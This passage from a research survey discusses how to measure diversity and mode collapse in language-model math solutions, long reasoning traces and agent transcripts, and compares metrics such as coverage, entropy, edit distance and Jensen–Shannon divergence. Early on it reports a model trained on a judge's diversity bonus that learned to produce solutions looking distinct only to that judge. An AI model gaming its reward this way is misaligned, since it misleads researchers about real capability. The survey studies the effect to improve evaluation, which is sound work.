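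That percentage is less striking than it looks, because most pairs share an approach when coverage is low. With groups of 60, 3 and 1, 88% of pairs do, so 88% of the gain would have come from *w* even if *w* and *b* had risen by the same amount. The equation reward gives clearer evidence, because equation diversity rose sharply in sets of solutions that shared an approach but stayed fairly steady in sets that mixed two approaches.

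Rewarding the number of approaches directly did not work either. Lee and colleagues had a Qwen judge group the 3B model's correct solutions during training and gave larger bonuses to solutions in smaller groups. With their main version of the bonus, coverage fell 18% (from 2.03 to 1.66) by the Qwen judge's count and 38% (from 2.30 to 1.43) by the count of GPT-5.2, which was not used in training. With all three versions, diversity was lower by GPT-5.2's count than after ordinary training. The model had apparently learned to write solutions that looked different only to the judge that rewarded it. This experiment used a single small model, but it suggests that researchers should not evaluate a trained model with the judge that supplied its reward.

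### Comparison with human strategies

Coverage measures how many approaches a model uses, but not which ones it misses. Yang and colleagues built a reference set of human solutions to identify the missing approaches. They took 80 problems from the American mathematics competitions AMC and AIME and sorted solutions from Art of Problem Solving, an online community, into 217 strategy families. Two pairs of coders labelled 30 of the problems and agreed well (kappa 0.865).

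Four leading models then solved each problem. When asked for a single solution, they were right 95% to 100% of the time. When asked for several strategies, Gemini gave 184 distinct valid strategies across the 80 problems, DeepSeek 152, GPT 151 and Claude 110. Together the models found 50 valid strategies missing from the human set. On a subset of 20 problems, the strongest model found 39 of the 55 human strategies (71%) after three runs.

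These numbers compare one model with a whole community, so they do not show that a typical person knows more strategies than a model. They also measure what a model can list when asked, rather than mode collapse. A model might list four strategies on request and still use the three colour cases every time someone just asks for the answer.

The reference set stays the same however long a response is, which is an advantage over counting whatever units an extractor finds. But a longer response has room for more strategies, so the model would probably recover more of the set. Yang and colleagues mostly used each provider's default settings and did not give the models equal budgets, so some of the difference between models may come from how much they wrote.

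### Comparing steps instead of whole texts

Reasoning path divergence is one of the few measures designed for long traces. In *Reasoning Path Divergence*, Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025) use a language model to summarise each solution in three to five steps, then embed each step. To compare two solutions, they match each step of the shorter summary to the most similar step of the longer one and average the cosine distances. If the shorter summary has three steps, with distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 from their matches, the score is 0.3.

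To test the measure, Ju and colleagues took 100 problems with at least ten long solutions each. Each method picked the pair it rated as most different, and a language model judged whether the two solutions used different strategies.

| Method of choosing the pair | Judged to be different strategies |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 27% |
| Embeddings of the full texts | 40% |
| Choice by a language model | 44% |
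| Embeddings of the summaries | 48% |
| Reasoning path divergence | 53% |

Most of the improvement over full-text embeddings came from summarising the solutions first. Matching steps added only five problems in a hundred, which could be chance. Many problems may have had only one strategy among their solutions, in which case even a perfect method could not have reached 100%. In a separate check, a language model found a single strategy for 58% of the problems from which this sample came. That would limit success to about 42%, but the new measure reached 53%, so the two judges probably differed on what counts as a separate strategy.

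Lee and colleagues found that the measure was no better than shared two-word sequences at comparing pairs of short solutions. The results may differ because a summary removes more irrelevant text from a long trace than from a short solution.

Limiting every summary to three to five steps keeps the number of steps from growing with trace length. But if one trace is ten times longer than another, each step in its summary has to cover about ten times as much text. A trace that tries coordinates, gives up and then succeeds by symmetry might be summarised as "set up the problem, use symmetry, compute the answer", which omits the first attempt. Even if the summary included both attempts, its score against a short solution by symmetry would be near zero, because only the shorter summary's steps need a match.

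In *ResearchMath-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) controlled for length differently, by matching traces on their number of thought units, which are segments of a trace. They compared attempts at research-level problems with traces from two existing training sets, DASD and Nemotron. After matching, they kept 3,893 of 4,000 traces from each set and computed Vendi scores for the traces and, separately, for the questions.

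| Training set | Vendi score, traces | Traces ÷ questions | Implied score, questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 101.3 | 0.67 | 151 |
| DASD | 117.0 | 0.71 | 165 |
| ResearchMath | 139.4 | 1.05 | 133 |

Each set contains traces for many different questions, so the first column mixes variety in reasoning with variety in topic. The ratio is meant to correct for this, but it depends on question length, which was not matched across the sets. The research questions average 1,192 characters. If the other questions are shorter, the embeddings of the research questions may be more alike for that reason alone, which would raise the ratio.

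Matching traces by their number of thought units also doesn't control for the length of each unit. A trace with the same number of units as another, each ten times longer, could still be matched with it, and the extra length could affect its embedding. The encoder was Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which, according to *PosIR*, favours the beginnings of texts. For traces of 10,000 tokens or more, the scores may therefore mostly reflect how the traces begin.

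### Actions and loops

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, ignore the content of each step and record only what kind of step it is. Language models divided 3,376 traces from coding tasks into eight kinds of reasoning action, such as understanding the problem, designing a solution and checking it. Human annotators agreed well with these labels (a kappa of 0.816). Yin and colleagues merged consecutive repeats and calculated how predictable the next action is:

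*H* = Σ *π_a* × (−Σ *P_ab* log₂ *P_ab*).

*P_ab* is the probability that action *b* follows action *a*, and *π_a* is the long-run share of action *a*. With eight actions, none of which can follow itself, *H* is at most log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. DeepSeek-R1's lowest value was 1.69 bits, on tasks that required predicting a program's output. That corresponds to about 3.2 equally likely next actions.

This entropy describes the style of the reasoning but not its strategy, since a proof by induction and a proof by contradiction can both go from understanding to design to checking. The entropy also cannot detect mode collapse, because ten copies of one trace have the same transition probabilities as a single copy.

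Because of the merging, making one unbroken block of checking ten times longer does not change the entropy. If the extra length adds new rounds of design and checking, the effect depends on how many traces the researcher pools. The DeepSeek-R1 traces that Yin and colleagues classed as valid average about 12 merged actions, and therefore 11 transitions, which is too few to estimate the probabilities of the 56 possible transitions. Entropy estimated from a single trace therefore comes out too low and tends to rise with the trace's length. Pooling hundreds of traces largely removes this bias.

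The actions may also get coarser in longer traces, as plot events do in longer stories. DeepSeek-R1's valid traces averaged 3,690 tokens and 18.6 actions before merging, or about 199 tokens per action. Its invalid traces averaged 6,609 tokens and 25.0 actions, or about 265 tokens per action. Invalid traces may differ in other ways, so length is only one possible explanation.

*PLDiv* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) uses the shape of a set of points instead. It connects all points within a certain distance of each other, then gradually increases that distance. As the distance grows, separate groups merge, and loops appear and later fill in. A group or loop that appears at distance *b* and disappears at distance *d* adds (*d* − *b*)²/4 to the score, with separate scores for groups and loops.

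Ba and colleagues took 90 reasoning problems with two correct solutions each. They drew each pair of solutions as two paths from the question to the answer, which form a loop when the solutions differ. Links between corresponding steps get shorter as the steps become more similar in meaning, which closes the gap between the paths. The researchers then gradually replaced the steps of one solution with paraphrases of the other's. After they had replaced every step, the loop score had fallen by 59.5%, compared with 9.0% for the group score and 4.2% for a Vendi score on the same distances. Distinct-1 rose by 0.5% because the paraphrases kept the wording varied.

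The loop score therefore meets one requirement for a measure of mode collapse, because it drops when content narrows. But the experiment suits it unusually well, because the graph guarantees that different routes form a loop. Differences in length could also distort the score. The method pairs steps by their relative position, so if one solution has 5 steps and the other has 50, each middle step of the short one corresponds to about 12 steps of the long one. If the first half of the long solution is a failed attempt, steps with the same content no longer line up, and the two solutions would look different even if they used the same strategy.

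Another drawback of the group score is that exact duplicates do not affect it. A set of nine identical solutions and one different one gets the same score as a set with one of each. This is a problem for measuring mode collapse, which is about how often a model repeats itself, though it may suit a researcher who wants to know what a dataset contains.

### What keeping only correct solutions changes

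Coverage counts only correct solutions, because otherwise a model could seem diverse just by making many kinds of mistake. Coverage therefore depends on both how often a model tries each approach and how often that approach succeeds. Suppose a base model tries two approaches equally often, and one succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%. Its correct solutions are split 80 to 20, and a random four of them include 1.59 distinct approaches on average. If training raises the weaker approach's success rate to 80%, the split becomes even and coverage rises to 1.88, although the model still tries both approaches equally often. A study of exploration should therefore also report the approaches in failed attempts.

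The restriction also limits which problems can be used. Lee and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per problem and kept only the problems that every version of the 3B model, including the weak base model, solved correctly at least 16 times. This makes the comparison fair but removes the hardest problems. Harder collections contain more problems with several workable approaches, so training may affect diversity differently on the problems that were left out.

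The method becomes impractical for research-level problems. In Son and colleagues' tests, two language models judged only 3.7% and 4.3% of sampled research-level traces to be correct. At a 4% success rate, a researcher would need about 400 attempts at a typical problem to collect 16 correct solutions.

Filtering can also remove long traces more often than short ones. Yin and colleagues labelled traces as valid if their reasoning was consistent and made steady progress, which is not the same as having a correct answer. In code generation, DeepSeek-R1's invalid traces averaged 17,163 tokens and its valid ones 7,102. Across all tasks, 15% of its traces were invalid, compared with 40% for a smaller model trained on its outputs. If wrong answers follow the same pattern, keeping only traces with correct answers would discard far more long traces from the smaller model.

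A correct final answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. Lee and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for their 80 human-labelled pairs, but their large-scale tests checked only the answers, so a faulty method that happened to reach the right answer could count as a new approach. Filtering traces by their answers after they are written at least doesn't affect how the model writes them. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* that showing a model the answer beforehand does shape the trace.

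### From short solutions to long traces

The coverage results come from models that wrote at most 4,096 tokens per solution during training, whereas the traces in *ResearchMath-14K* average 10,000 to 13,000 tokens. Paraphrase will probably distort diversity scores at any length. The effect of shared setup is harder to predict, because restating the problem takes up a smaller share of a long trace, but models may add other shared text, such as stock phrases before each check.

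The drop in coverage after training may not carry over to traces either. A reasoning model could explore three approaches in its trace but report only the shortest in its solution, so its solutions would look collapsed even though its search was still broad. The reverse can happen if a model always searches the same way but sometimes stops at a different point. Researchers therefore need to score traces and solutions separately.

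The coverage formula can handle traces that contain several approaches. A judge would list every approach that a trace seriously attempts, and *nᵢ* would become the number of traces that contain approach *i*. Suppose all ten of model A's traces try both induction and contradiction, while five of model B's traces try only induction and the other five try only contradiction.

| | One trace | Five traces |
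|---|---|---|
| Expected approaches, model A | 2 | 2 |
| Expected approaches, model B | 1 | 1.99 |

Model A has more diversity within each trace but none across traces, so a user who samples again learns nothing new. Reporting only the figure for five traces would hide this difference. Longer traces can raise the figure for one trace because they have room for more attempts, so the increase from one trace to five is more informative about mode collapse.

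Researchers would need to validate the judge again for this task, because people would have to agree on what counts as a serious attempt. One test would take solutions that each use one known approach and make them ten times longer by adding checks and failed calculations that use the same approach. The judge should still find one approach in each. A researcher could then replace some of the added text with a serious attempt at a second approach, keeping the length the same, and the judge should find two.

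## How can diversity be measured in agent transcripts?

Software logs every tool call an agent makes, so agent transcripts are easier to divide into countable units than stories or proofs. Differences in length are a bigger problem, because one agent may take 10 steps on a task that takes another agent 80. Most of the measures below come from research on reliability, where similar runs are desirable. Researchers studying mode collapse can use the same measures to test whether runs are too similar.

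### What a transcript holds

In *SWE-Master* (2026), each step of a coding agent consists of a written thought, a tool call and the tool's result, such as a file, a program's output or an error log. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines transcripts from several recent systems and finds that tool results take up the largest share of the text and keep growing during a run.

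A text diversity score for a whole transcript mostly reflects copied files and logs. If two runs open the same 2,000-word file and then write completely different 50-word edits, they share almost 98% of their words. Fixed labels add to the overlap. In the training data of *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), for example, every terminal result begins with the same three words.

Scoring only the model's own text creates the opposite problem, because runs that take the same actions can word their answers differently. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, such as finding a free slot in a calendar. Fewer than 5% of the final answers matched word for word, even when the runs called the same tools in the same order. Researchers therefore usually discard the text and compare sequences of actions.

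### How much of each action to keep

An action in a transcript, such as "edit line 40 of parser.py", can be shortened to "edit parser.py" or just "edit". Keeping more detail produces more distinct sequences, as *Evaluating Predictive Business Process Monitoring Approaches on Small Event Logs* (2021) notes about records of business processes, but shortening the action to "edit" can make repairs to two different files look identical.

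The right level of detail for comparing actions depends on the environment. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. "Go to" made up 41% to 60% of the steps, and only the argument shows where the agent went. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, each model called 173 to 227 different functions, so function names alone distinguish most actions.

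Many coding agents have a command line as their only tool. A list of their tool calls by name shows only the number of steps, so researchers have to classify the commands. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) sorts the commands by subcommand and also divides each run into stages of exploring, localising the fault, implementing a change and verifying it.

The recording format can determine the result. In *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, Arigbabu (2026) gave three planning tasks to two agents built with different frameworks and models. The agents' action scores were identical because the software had logged every run as the same five planning steps.

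### Entropy over trajectories and tools

Arigbabu computes three entropies, all in bits. Action entropy uses each action's share of all actions, and tool entropy uses each tool's share of all tool calls. Trajectory entropy uses the share of runs that follow each exact sequence from start to finish.

Action and tool entropy cannot detect mode collapse. The planning agents took five different steps in every run, which gives an action entropy of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. But all the runs were identical, so trajectory entropy was zero.

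Trajectory entropy does compare runs, but it saturates as they get longer. If two runs that have matched so far also match at the next step with probability 0.95, they match over 20 steps 36% of the time, but over 60 steps only 4.6% of the time. Among ten 60-step runs, about two of the 45 pairs would match. The entropy is then close to its maximum of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so it can rise only slightly even if agreement drops to 50% per step.

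Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, counted distinct sequences in ten runs on each of 200 questions that required combining several documents. Four models averaged 2.3 to 4.2 distinct sequences per question. Questions with longer runs had more distinct sequences, with rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.74. Harder questions might cause both longer runs and more distinct sequences, but part of the correlation would appear even if difficulty had no effect on how often runs agree at each step.

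Runs on that test averaged only four to five steps. On software repairs, with the same command-line setup for every model, average lengths ranged from 10.5 steps for GPT-5 to 81.8 for Gemini 3 Pro. At 95% agreement per step, two runs would match at every step 58% of the time at GPT-5's length and 1.5% at Gemini's. For the software repairs, Mehta instead compared the variation in step counts, which avoids saturation but does not measure what the agents did.

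Pooling tasks can also overstate diversity. In a test with synthetic transcripts, Arigbabu reports trajectory entropies of up to 1.89 bits from three runs on each of six tasks. Three runs of one task cannot exceed log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, so these figures must combine tasks. An agent that followed a different fixed routine for each task would have a pooled score of log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, even though its behaviour on each task never varied. Trajectory entropy should therefore be calculated separately for each task and then averaged.

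### Edit distance

Edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one action sequence into another, gives credit for partial matches. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide it by the length of the longer sequence and average over pairs of runs. Yagubyan subtracts the same normalized distance from 1 to get a similarity score, which averaged 0.87 for tool names. The similarity of arguments was 0.69, but that comparison matches calls by position, so one extra call can misalign all the later ones.

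Dividing by the longer length does not remove the effect of length. If a 20-step run is identical to the first 20 steps of a 60-step run, turning it into the longer run takes 40 insertions, and the distance is 40/60, or 0.67. In general, runs of *m* and *n* steps, with *n* the larger, have a distance of at least 1 − *m*/*n*. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) describes a software repair that took an agent 164 steps with its full history and 56 with a shortened one. Their lengths alone make the distance between those runs at least 0.66.

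Extra steps can also lower the distance. Two 20-step runs that differ in five steps have a distance of 0.25. If both then perform the same 40 checks, the distance falls to 0.08.

*COGENT* (2026) avoids the minimum by ignoring whatever the longer run does after the shorter one ends, so the 20-step and 60-step runs have a distance of zero despite the 40 extra steps. Zhai and Wang (2026), in *Selective Rollout*, compare a fixed number of opening steps, which treats all runs equally but misses later differences. Comparing only later steps is also biased, because the runs still going are increasingly the long, failed ones (*Rep2Skill*, 2026).

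### Action pairs and profiles

*Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) compares models by several distances, including one based on pairs of consecutive actions. It lists the distinct pairs in each run, such as "search, open" and "open, edit". The distance between two runs is 1 minus the overlap of their lists, measured by the Jaccard index. Pairs preserve some information about order, and one inserted step changes only a few of them.

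A profile is the share of steps that each kind of action takes up. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two profiles *p* and *q* with their average *m*:

*JSD* = *H*(*m*) − (*H*(*p*) + *H*(*q*))/2.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two action profiles, with entropies in bits, is 0 if the profiles are identical and 1 if they have no actions in common. Some studies report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, so a divergence of 0.04 in one paper can correspond to a distance of 0.20 in another.

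Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, say that normalised profiles reflect how an agent uses its actions rather than how long it runs. This is true of an agent's underlying profile, but a short run gives only a noisy estimate of it. The table shows how length alone affects three measures. The last two rows assume that agents choose at random among eight equally likely actions.

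| Two runs of equal length | 20 steps | 60 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of matching throughout, at 95% agreement per step | 36% | 4.6% | 0.004% |
| Overlap of action pairs | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence of profiles | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Exact matching makes longer runs look more diverse, while the other two measures make them look more alike. Pair overlap rises with length because only 64 pairs are possible, and a long run eventually contains nearly all of them. Single-action overlap saturates even sooner. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Ma and colleagues found that this overlap predicted success no better than chance for any of their three models, perhaps because nearly every run used the same few kinds of action.

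Researchers can reduce the noise by pooling actions from many runs before comparing profiles, as *COGENT* does, but a 60-step run then counts three times as much as a 20-step run. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) built profiles from 100 transcripts for each of three agents, using a taxonomy of 10 actions and 46 subactions. The Jensen–Shannon distance was 0.060 to 0.069 between samples from the same agent and 0.149 to 0.244 between agents. Some of the difference between agents comes from their tasks, because one solved mathematics problems while the other two repaired software.

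Stable profiles suggest that agents have habits. *AgentHabit* (2026) describes a classifier that used behavioural labels to identify, with 92.2% accuracy, which of two models had produced a transcript. But like action entropy, a profile averaged over many runs cannot reveal collapse.

### Similarity of feature vectors

In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) summarised 9,191 software-repair runs by 12 features, including the number of steps and the share of steps spent editing. They trained a classifier to predict success from these features, then described each run by how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction. Their score is the average cosine similarity of these descriptions.

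| System | Across all tasks | Within the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.833 | 0.807 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.766 | 0.564 |
| Llama 405B | 0.071 | 0.348 |
| Llama 70B | 0.065 | 0.305 |

The two columns show similarity within a task and across tasks. A high value in the first means that an agent repeats its approach when it retries a task, and a high value in the second may mean that it applies one routine to every task.

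The scores depend heavily on the classifier. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the standardised features directly, all six systems scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the gap between Claude and Llama disappeared. Run length is also one of the features. Runs in one cluster averaged 21 steps and succeeded 35% of the time, while those in another averaged 104 steps and succeeded 7% of the time. Two short runs could therefore look similar because their length predicts success, even if the agent took different actions.

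### Comparing choices made in the same situation

Once two runs diverge, their tenth steps may respond to different situations. Ma and colleagues therefore match steps by situation instead of position. They merge identical states from ten runs into one graph and compare the actions that agents took from each state. The agreement at a state is the share of pairs of runs that chose the same action, which is Simpson's *D* applied to actions. In one household task, five runs began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop, so 20 of the 45 pairs matched and the agreement was 0.44. All ten runs later reached the same place and acted identically from then on.

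The overall score depends on the length of the runs, although the score for a single state does not. To calculate the overall score, each state's score is multiplied by the number of runs that visited the state, and the sum of these results is divided by the total number of actions. A run counts only once per state, however often it returns. If ten identical runs each alternate between the same two states for 40 steps, the sum is 20 and the total number of actions is 400, so the overall score is only 0.05 out of 1 even though the runs are identical.

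This may help the score predict success, which is its purpose. Failed runs on ALFWorld tasks were two to three times as long as successful ones, so a measure that penalises long loops will often identify failures. But a measure of mode collapse should show that looping copies are alike, so a score's accuracy in predicting success is weak evidence that it measures diversity.

### What to count instead

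The vocabulary indices could in principle be applied to actions, but their usual settings do not suit so few kinds of action. With eight kinds, the type-token ratio is at most 8/12, or 0.67, at the twelfth step of a segment. MTLD usually ends a segment when the ratio falls below 0.72, so no segment could be longer than 12 steps. The version with a minimum segment length of ten would therefore give every long transcript a score between 10 and 12.

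HD-D's usual sample of 42 would contain nearly all eight kinds, even if one of them dominates:

| Shares of the eight actions in a long run | Expected kinds in 42 steps | Expected kinds in 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All equally common | 7.97 | 3.90 |
| One at 65%, the others at 5% each | 7.19 | 2.58 |

A sample of five distinguishes the two runs much better. Sampling action pairs instead of single actions would also retain some information about order.

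Researchers can measure collapse by comparing samples drawn within one run with samples drawn across runs. Suppose each of ten runs contains 12 equally common action pairs. If every run contains the same 12, two pairs drawn from different runs match 8.3% of the time, as often as two from the same run. If five runs contain one set of 12 and the other five a completely different set, the rate across runs falls to 3.7%, while the rate within runs stays at 8.3%. Extra steps do not change these expected rates if the mix of pairs stays the same. A burst of retries would change the mix, so it helps to merge consecutive repeats of an action first.

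Subgoals are probably a better unit than steps for long runs. A 60-step repair might reduce to five subgoals, such as reproducing the error, finding the faulty function and changing the parser. If two runs agree on each subgoal with probability 0.95, they agree on all five 77% of the time, so whole routes can be compared without nearly every pair counting as different. The labels need to name the file or function, because generic labels such as "exploring", "editing" and "testing" would fit nearly every repair.

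Once each run is reduced to a route, the coverage formula used for mathematical approaches gives the expected number of distinct routes in a small sample of runs. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) provides a precedent by applying ecologists' estimates of unseen species to event logs. It warns that a small sample may by chance contain no kind that occurs only once, which makes the sample look complete when it is not.

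A language model would probably have to label the subgoals, and its labels could get coarser as transcripts get longer. A simple check is to add retries and repeated file reads to a transcript and confirm that the list of subgoals stays the same.

### Collapse or competence

If a task has only one sensible route, a good agent's runs should be similar. Rabanser and colleagues consider consistent trajectories valuable where people need to audit an agent, but less desirable in open-ended creative work. Yagubyan's ambiguous tasks, such as helping someone prepare for tomorrow's meetings, allow several strategies. The similarity of tool sequences was 0.79 on these tasks and 0.89 on the other tasks. To decide whether 0.79 indicates collapse, we would need to know how many good strategies each task has.

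Similar runs do not always succeed either. Zhai and Wang sampled eight runs on each of 100 ALFWorld tasks and found 21 groups whose first ten steps were nearly identical. All eight runs succeeded in seven of these groups and all eight failed in ten. Mehta found that on 5.5% to 10% of questions, depending on the model, an agent used at most two sequences and usually gave the wrong answer.

Comparing only successful runs removes the variety that comes from failing in different ways. Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained agents with an added reward for visiting different locations, then compared only their successful runs (*Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*).

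| Weight of the diversity reward | Success | Diversity of locations | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.6% | 0.086 | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 92.1% | 0.094 | 9.6 |
| 0.3 | 90.5% | 0.132 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 90.0% | 0.136 | 8.1 |

Longer runs cannot explain the whole increase, because the most diverse agent took the fewest steps. Penalising repeated words during generation raised the original agent's diversity only to 0.087 or 0.090. On the task of putting a spray bottle in a cabinet, the original agent followed the same six-action route in all eight runs. The agent with a weight of 0.3 varied its route and also succeeded every time.

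Fu and colleagues also selected tasks that they had verified could be solved in other ways. When users restricted the locations an agent could use, the diversity-trained agent complied and succeeded 8.3 percentage points more often than the original. When something in the environment changed, it succeeded 7.5 points more often. Tasks with verified alternatives are the best ones for detecting collapse, because a lack of other routes cannot explain similar runs.

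Counting only successful runs can distort a comparison of diversity in two ways. An agent that succeeds in three runs out of ten has fewer chances to show different routes than one that succeeds in nine, so the comparison should use equal numbers of successful runs. As with mathematical solutions, a route the agent tries often can also be missing from the sample because it often fails.

### Differences between environments and settings

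Diversity scores from different environments are rarely comparable. *AgentMark* (2026) compares agents' distributions over possible behaviours across repeated runs. The average divergence was 0.18 in ToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks, and 0.46 in ALFWorld. The paper attributes the gap to ToolBench's more constrained choice of actions, but the two tests also used different models. At the first step, before the runs could branch, the divergences were almost the same (0.070 and 0.077).

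Changing the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, can shorten one model's runs and lengthen another's. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), removing the planning component cut a small model's median run from about 40 turns to 5, and the model often stopped without editing anything. The same change lengthened a larger model's median run from 74 turns to 108. Using the same harness for every model therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison of diversity, because the harness may suit some models better than others.

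Sampling settings can also make a model appear to have collapsed. Gemini 3 Pro at first produced identical action sequences in more than 99% of Mehta's runs, even at a temperature of 0.7. The service did not fully apply the temperature unless the request also set a second sampling parameter. Once that parameter was set, the model averaged 3.2 distinct sequences in ten runs.
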